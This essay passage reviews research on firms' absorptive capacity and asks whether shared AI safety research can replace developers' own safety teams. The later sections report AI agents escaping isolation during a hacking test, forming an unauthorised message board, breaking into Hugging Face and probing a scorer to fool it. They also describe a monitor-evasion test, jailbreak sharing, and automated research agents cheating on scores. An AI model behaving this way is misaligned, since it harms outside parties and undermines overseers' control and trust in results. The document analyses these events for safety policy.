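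The ratio can also mislead, because a firm that understands only one result and uses it gets a perfect score. Firm B may be in more danger than it looks, since Volberda and colleagues warn that firms that concentrate on exploiting knowledge can profit in the short term and then get stuck with what they already do well. Firm A might have been right to reject most of the 54 results it understood but did not use. Its scientists would then have saved it from many bad projects, but its realised capacity would not show this.

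The best reason to keep potential and realised capacity separate is that different practices seem to strengthen them. In a 2005 study of units within one large company, Jansen, Van den Bosch and Volberda found that job rotation, participation in decisions and links between departments mainly raised potential capacity, while close ties among employees mainly raised realised capacity. A consortium member that has trouble using what it understands might therefore gain little from the job rotation that Cohen and Levinthal admired in Japanese firms.

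The later paper *Validation of an instrument* turned the four steps and the two groups into a questionnaire. This questionnaire measures absorptive capacity more directly than research spending does, but its validity depends on whether the division into steps is sound.

### The lost step, the order and the politics

Todorova and Durisin (2007), in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*, argued that Zahra and George had left out the first step in Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article, which is recognising the value of outside knowledge. Acquisition is a poor substitute for this step, because a firm can subscribe to every journal in its field without knowing which articles matter. Lockout also begins at this step. Researchers have since tried to define and measure it, for example in *The Antecedents of Recognize the Value in the Absorptive Capacity*, which looks for it in individuals,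 workgroups and processes.

They also disputed the order of the steps. In Wikipedia's summary, a firm assimilates knowledge that fits its existing ideas and transforms its ideas when the knowledge does not fit, so transformation is an alternative to assimilation rather than a later step. A maker of electromechanical calculators could assimilate an improved gear, but had to change its whole idea of a calculator to use a chip.

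If they are right, transformation is part of understanding and belongs with potential capacity, leaving only exploitation in realised capacity. A questionnaire that adds up scores for all four steps also becomes hard to interpret. A firm that takes in only outside knowledge that fits its existing ideas will score low on transformation because it never needed to do any.

The last objection in this group concerns power. Easterby-Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a British internet company they call WebCo, which had about 200 employees and took over ten struggling firms between 2003 and 2005. In the first takeover, it paid about £450,000 and got a data centre that had originally cost over £20 million. Nobody at WebCo objected, because the staff didn't have to change how they worked.

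The fifth, a firm they call Wizard, was better than WebCo at selling more to its existing customers. WebCo relied mostly on cold calls to find new ones. WebCo's training manager wanted to adopt Wizard's methods, but its sales manager, who thought good salespeople were motivated by money and by being the best, wanted to keep the cold calls. Senior management backed the training manager and merged the sales and customer service teams. The sales manager and several sales agents left. Within about a year, senior managers had lost some of their enthusiasm for the training manager's project team, and the training manager had left too.

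Both managers understood what Wizard did. The outcome depended on whom senior management backed, and no measure of WebCo's knowledge would have predicted it. This one case doesn't show how common such conflicts are, but a similar one arose at MCC's member companies, where researchers treated the consortium as a competitor for their own funding.

Todorova and Durisin also wanted to add feedback, because learning builds the capacity to learn more. Volberda and colleagues found that most researchers accept this in principle but study firms without accounting for change over time.

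### Looking for routines

Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2011), in *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, wrote that the practices behind absorptive capacity remained a "black box" after twenty years and thousands of papers. They proposed looking for routines, a firm's regular ways of doing things. Firms use some routines to find and take in outside knowledge and others to create and manage knowledge internally, and they have to balance the two.

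Their model distinguishes a metaroutine, which is a general task that many firms have to perform, from a practised routine, which is the particular way one firm performs it. For example, every consortium member needs some way to bring the programme's results to its engineers. NCR sent visiting scientists to look around MCC, and another member might hold a monthly meeting about the reports. The second firm would score low on a questionnaire about visiting scientists even if its meetings worked just as well.

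If practised routines are specific to each firm, that explains why simple measures can fail, but it also makes measurement harder, because somebody has to observe the routines on site and judge which ones serve the same purpose. Lewin and colleagues called their model a first step towards a usable measure. They suggested that the firms that adopt new practices early are those that combine their routines well, while most firms imitate. Testing this risks circular reasoning unless researchers assess the routines before they know which firms succeeded.

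### Does the link with performance survive?

Zou and colleagues sorted their studies by how researchers had measured absorptive capacity. They used the term "archival" for measures taken from existing records, such as research intensity. The table shows the average correlation with each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of absorptive capacity | Outcome | Correlation |
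|---|---|---|
| Archival | Innovation, all studies | 0.135 |
| Archival | Innovation, firms compared at one time | 0.200 |
| Archival | Innovation, data over several periods | 0.041 |
| Archival | Financial results from accounts | −0.005 |
| Survey | Innovation | 0.476 |
| Survey | Knowledge gained from other firms | 0.394 |
| Survey | Financial performance as managers perceive it | 0.364 |
| Survey | Financial results from accounts | 0.171 |

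Absorptive capacity accounts for about 23 percent of the differences in innovation between firms when measured by survey and about 2 percent when measured from archival data. In archival studies with data over several periods, it accounts for less than 0.2 percent. All of the survey studies compared firms at one time, so the fairest comparison is with archival studies that did the same. The correlation between absorptive capacity and innovation is 0.476 in the survey studies and 0.200 in those archival studies.

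One explanation for the gap is that surveys measure the concept more closely. Managers can describe whether their firm uses outside ideas, which research spending does not reveal. The other explanation is that the same manager often rates both the firm's ability to learn and its success, and a manager who is proud of the firm will rate both highly. Zou and colleagues corrected their figures for random errors in the answers, but that correction does not remove the effect of a manager's optimism.

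The last two rows of the table help to separate these explanations because they use the same type of measure for absorptive capacity and differ only in how researchers judged success. The correlation falls by more than half, from 0.364 to 0.171, when researchers use firms' accounts instead of managers' impressions. That suggests managers' impressions inflate the correlation a good deal, though profits also depend on much besides innovation and may take years to respond. The lower figure comes from only 12 correlations, and its margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.29.

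The link between absorptive capacity and innovation appears with every measure, but it is very small in archival data, which depend least on managers' opinions. The link with financial results appears only when managers describe their own firm's capacity. Even the small archival link with innovation may come entirely from what firms discover for themselves.

A zero correlation between research spending and profit is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's model. In the model, a firm adds research until the last unit only just pays for itself, so a firm that spends more than another need not earn more. Rivals may also absorb the same knowledge and compete the profit away, which is especially likely in a consortium where every member receives the same reports.

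Zou and colleagues argue that absorptive capacity raises financial performance only through innovation and knowledge gained from other firms. In their statistical model, its direct link with performance falls from 0.127 to 0.005 once they include those two outcomes. But they had to take two of the correlations from an earlier meta-analysis, and correlations cannot show whether absorptive capacity or performance came first, since a profitable firm can afford more researchers.

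*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (2018) treats a firm's effort to build knowledge as only one of three dimensions of absorptive capacity. Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* that earlier work had largely overlooked the effect of the knowledge around a firm. Studies need to compare firms with different amounts of knowledge around them to tell absorption from invention.

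### Which earlier findings depend on the measure

The criticism most weakens studies that treat a firm's patents or research spending as a sign of its ability to learn. Arora and Gambardella, for example, found that companies with more patents formed more links in biotechnology. Those patents may reflect inventiveness or ambition as easily as an ability to learn from others.

This objection largely does not apply to Cohen and Levinthal's own regressions, though the other doubts about them remain. Those regressions treated research spending as the outcome to explain, not as a measure of absorptive capacity.

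The Belgian and Dutch studies of making and buying technology also hold up fairly well. They estimate how much more outside knowledge is worth to a firm that does its own research, so the value of the firm's own discoveries is on both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out. They cannot show why outside knowledge is worth more to such a firm. A firm with a laboratory may also have better links between departments, and those links may explain much of the difference.

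Some of the older evidence looks stronger in light of these criticisms. Lee and Allen counted conversations between engineers, which is close to what Lewin and colleagues later asked for. Mowery and colleagues tracked citations between partners' patents, so they did not have to assume that a firm's budget measured its ability to learn. They found that research spending made no clear difference, as the critics would expect.

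The economic models are valid as deductions without any measurements, but they assume that firms doing the same amount of research absorb the same share of outside knowledge. Firms A and B show how widely two such firms could differ. The models may describe an average firm adequately, but they are little help in deciding how large a particular member's laboratory should be. A member like Firm A could conceivably cut its laboratory, spend part of the savings on closer contact between its scientists and its product divisions, and use more of the consortium's results than before.

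## Can shared safety research replace an AI developer's own safety teams?

The largest AI developers compete to sell models but share some of their safety research, which includes work on making models do what people intend, finding out how they fail, and limiting the harm when they do. If firms in research consortia keep their own laboratories because they need them to use the shared results, AI developers may have to keep their own safety teams for the same reason, however much they share.

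The inference that shared safety research cannot replace a developer's own safety teams comes from theory and from evidence about other industries. Cohen and Levinthal's regressions covered American manufacturers in the 1970s, and MCC worked on computers and chips. The reasoning is that each developer needs people who can judge shared results and adapt them to its own models, and people learn to do this mostly by doing safety research there. Even a very large pool of shared research would therefore not remove the need for in-house safety research.

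If all three steps hold, a developer needs some safety researchers of its own. This does not imply that today's safety teams are the right size, or that every developer must do original safety research instead of adapting what others find.

### What developers share now

The closest thing to a consortium is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

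A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are among the easiest kinds of shared knowledge to absorb, because a consortium member can try a rival's jailbreaks on its own model in an afternoon. But if one works, the member still has to change its own model or filters, and the collection of prompts does not include a fix.

The pool also funds a small amount of research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) reports that more than $10 million has been allocated through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That is about $200 million a year each. The two figures may not count the same things, but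 a fund of this size could not replace even one large developer's research.

Some safety work is hard to pool at any size. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and warns that a scheme that confuses the three may do none of them well. A developer whose model misbehaves needs people who can act that day.

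### Adapting results to a different model

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day. Anthropic tested models in difficult invented situations to see, for example, whether they would help a user plan a crime or encourage a user who seemed deluded.

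Anthropic's researchers knew these tests well, since they had built most of them, but they knew much less about OpenAI's models. Their software was designed for Anthropic's model, Claude, and described tools in plain text rather than through the mechanism OpenAI provides. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all conversations, which Bowman and colleagues blame almost entirely on their own software. They left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with the software.

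Such problems can change a conclusion. In one test, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but the software discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between steps. Bowman and colleagues think most of the gap came from how well each model could work under those conditions. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have misread them as showing that the Claude models were more dangerous.

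A developer that borrows a rival's test, even one released openly for free as several of Anthropic's were, also has to fit it to its own model and know when a strange result comes from a bad fit. This supports the first step of the inference, but meeting the need does not take much research. A few good engineers who know the model could probably do most of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI also each learned something about their own models from the other's imperfect tests. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's results showed them limitations in Claude.

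Methods of fixing a model may transfer better than tests do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce particular faults in small, openly available models. The improvement held when the best methods were run again on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A shared method of this kind is close to a finished product that a consortium member can use with little research of its own.

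Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way however a user frames a question, but it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. A developer therefore needs to know its own model's faults before it adopts a method developed elsewhere.

### Why the knowledge might be hard to use

Safety research has several of the features that Cohen and Levinthal thought made outside knowledge hard to absorb, including rapid change. Anthropic and OpenAI published their results in August 2025, less than two months after the tests. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested a successor to Claude Opus 4. The findings about particular models were already partly out of date, but the lessons about how to test still applied.

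Much of the knowledge is also tacit or unpublished. Bowman and colleagues write that the science of these tests is far from mature and that designing each scenario involves an enormous number of choices. They add that companies do a significant part of the work internally and publish it late or never. A team that has designed such scenarios can probably judge which results to trust better than one that has only read about them.

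Confidentiality adds a difficulty that Cohen and Levinthal did not emphasise. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. A method that depends on how a developer trained its model may be of little use to a rival that does not know those details, even if the rival's staff have the background to understand the method.

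A firm can make up for a lack of access by letting outsiders in, but for a lack of background only by building expertise.

### What insiders and outsiders could each find out

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these two problems apart. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to look at what the agents had done.

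Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. The investigators worked out how roughly 1,200 agents came to share an unauthorised message board, how they divided up work, and why about 700 joined the attack.

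In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat on their test by finding or stealing the solutions. METR's outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because OpenAI also described attempts to deceive the scorer. But a developer that wants to prevent a repeat would look for different behaviour depending on which account it believed.

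Only OpenAI traced the behaviour back to its origin. Its staff searched millions of records from past training and testing. They found that attempts to probe computer systems outside the task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. They also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

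METR's investigators could not have done this, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the training out of the investigation. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They also could not question the main model, though OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the terms. During their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. They received nearly 1,200, including some of the same ones, only after they pointed out what was missing.

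All of these limits concern access, and none suggests that the outsiders would have failed to understand the training records if they had seen them. Just before it agreed the terms with OpenAI, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

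The outsiders from METR did depend on people who had worked with the systems. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data. Without those researchers, METR would have had to reconstruct much of that background from the records. This is modest evidence for the second step, since the nine presumably knew the answers from working there, but it does not show that they had to be safety researchers.

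Having knowledgeable staff did not prevent the incident. Axios summarised the findings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant the message board was.

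Cohen and Levinthal's point about communication applies here, because some employees had the knowledge but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. More shared research would not have closed that gap, nor would a bigger safety team that the people in charge did not listen to.

### Evaluators inside the company

If access is the main obstacle, developers could remove it by letting outside researchers work inside their companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

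Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, including details of how a model is built.

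OpenAI has not gone as far. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He still welcomes the agreements and allows that the company may treat them as a first step.

Embedded evaluators are the most serious challenge to the second step, because they could learn a developer's systems from the inside without working for it. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can bring experience from one company to the other, within the limits of confidentiality. A developer might therefore get better judgement from such a group than from a small team of its own that has only seen one company's models.

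But the evaluators find and assess risks, and somebody else has to fix them. A developer that closed its safety team and kept the evaluators would have a list of problems and nobody to work on them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also assumes that the company has a team for METR to learn from, since Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match what people intend.

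The evaluators' findings need interpreting too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative about a model outside the settings where researchers tested it. Somebody who knows how customers and employees use the model has to judge whether a worrying test result would matter in practice.

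There are also few evaluators, and the companies largely set their terms. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, do the work, and nobody has settled how to pay for it. Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already has a joint business. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide.

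CNBC also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less from employees who are afraid to talk to them. An outside group can be a good check on a safety team, but it is a risky replacement because it relies on the company's goodwill.

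### Automated safety researchers

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that software could do some of the adapting. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five tests. It could then see the other agents' results and try again.

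For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Using the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

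Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Perhaps more telling, starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to how well they did.

The agents made good use of other people's research. Nearly all their methods for reducing flattery built on one published approach. In a test on reducing flattery, removing the survey of published research cut the agents' score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, and removing the forum where they shared results cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer with few safety researchers could use agents to turn a large public literature into working fixes. That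 challenges the claim that a firm must do research to be able to use outside research.

The researchers also tested the agents on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released version scored 72 percent. The comparison overstates the agent's performance because the agent was trying to raise the score on that same audit. The early version had also already received some safety-relevant training from Anthropic's staff.

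The agents still needed people to decide what counted as a fault and how to measure it. The message board at OpenAI shows why this is hard to automate. OpenAI created a test of whether its models would compromise computer systems during hacking exercises only after the models had done so. Before then, agents like those Chen and colleagues built would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as the first weakness of their approach.

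Chen and colleagues gave their agents a clear score, which an independent program calculated. This explains why their results look so much better than those of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did the engineering well but made poor decisions in open-ended research. Where such a score exists, agents can take over much of the work of adapting methods. Deciding what to score is closer to the first part of absorptive capacity, recognising what matters.

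Somebody also has to check the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (about 2.4 percent), mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. They caught the cheating by having another program read the agents' work afterwards, and they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might get away with more. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the agents, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable.

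### Would more sharing make developers do more research?

Under the 1989 model, sharing could instead lead developers to expand their safety teams. If a rival's safer AI model does not cut a developer's profits, the developer loses nothing when its research leaks and still benefits from being able to learn from others' research.

A developer may even benefit when a rival's model is safer. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety in September 2026, after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so an accident at one developer may well bring scrutiny to the others. In that case, a developer would gain from helping its rivals understand its safety findings.

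The next table uses the earlier illustration, in which the absorbed share is x/(x + 10), a unit of research costs 1 and a unit of knowledge earns 0.5. The second column shows how much research a firm does as outside knowledge grows. The third column shows the same for a firm that does only enough research to reach a fixed standard, set here at 60 units of knowledge.

| Outside knowledge available | Own research, if every unit of knowledge pays | Own research, if the firm only needs 60 units |
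|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 53.2 | 1.7 |

When more knowledge is shared, the first firm expands its laboratory and the second cuts its own to almost nothing. Neither has to worry about rivals. They respond differently because the first still benefits from extra safety after meeting the standard, while the second does not. A developer that treats safety as a test to pass before release will use shared research to pass it at lower cost. One that finds customers will pay for more reliable models, or that fears a serious accident, has reason to keep improving safety after passing.

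The second firm never closes its laboratory completely, because at x = 0 it could use none of the shared research. The formula assumes this, and the result no longer holds if agents can absorb research for a firm with no researchers.

The condition can also fail in other ways. Some customers may choose a model for its safety, particularly companies that let AI agents use their internal systems. A rival that fixes the problem first would then take customers. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, so a developer that shares them helps its rivals improve their products too. And if most of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who are not its customers, the developer may earn too little from safety research to do much of it, however much it could learn from others. In the illustration with 100 units of outside knowledge, a firm that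 earns less than about 0.09 from each unit of knowledge does no research.

What developers share gives some idea of how much they fear helping rivals. They exchange jailbreaks and publish tests, which suggests that they lose little when a rival's defences improve. They keep training details to themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum says its sharing system protects intellectual property. The condition therefore seems to hold better for knowledge about threats than for knowledge about how to train a safe model, though developers may keep the second kind secret for security as well as for profit.

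### How many researchers, and what should they work on?

The evidence for keeping some in-house capacity is that tests need fitting to each model, a developer must know its model's faults before it can choose a fix, and outside investigators rely on people who know the systems. None of these documents compares a developer that has a safety team with one that does not, so they illustrate the case for in-house capacity but don't test it. Several also come from companies that benefit from appearing to need, and to have, strong safety teams.

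They do not show how large the teams should be. Tom's Guide repeats a figure from the film *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The article does not explain how the film's makers counted. Even an accurate count would only show what developers have chosen, and firms in the 1989 model maximize their own profit. A team could be large enough to absorb all the shared research its employer wants and still be much smaller than the public needs.

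If AI agents can test hundreds of methods for a few dollars an hour, a developer may need fewer people to develop fixes but more to design tests, look for new faults and check the agents' work.

The claim that each developer must do original safety research has the least support. Wiethaus's models separate absorbing knowledge from inventing, and the chip makers Lim studied learned to use copper wiring mostly from IBM and others. An AI developer could likewise read OpenAI's account of the message board and search its own training records for the same behaviour. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the search would be worthwhile. The search would require people who know where the records are, what normal behaviour looks like and how to judge an odd case, but they would not have to make new scientific discoveries.

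This works for a developer that follows others. A developer that trains the most capable models is more like IBM, since some faults will appear in its models first, before anyone else has findings to share. OpenAI's agents, running on a model the company never intended to release, used message boards during training for weeks before anyone outside could have known. Someone with access to that model, whether OpenAI's employees or embedded evaluators, had to do the original research because pooled research could not have supplied the answer.
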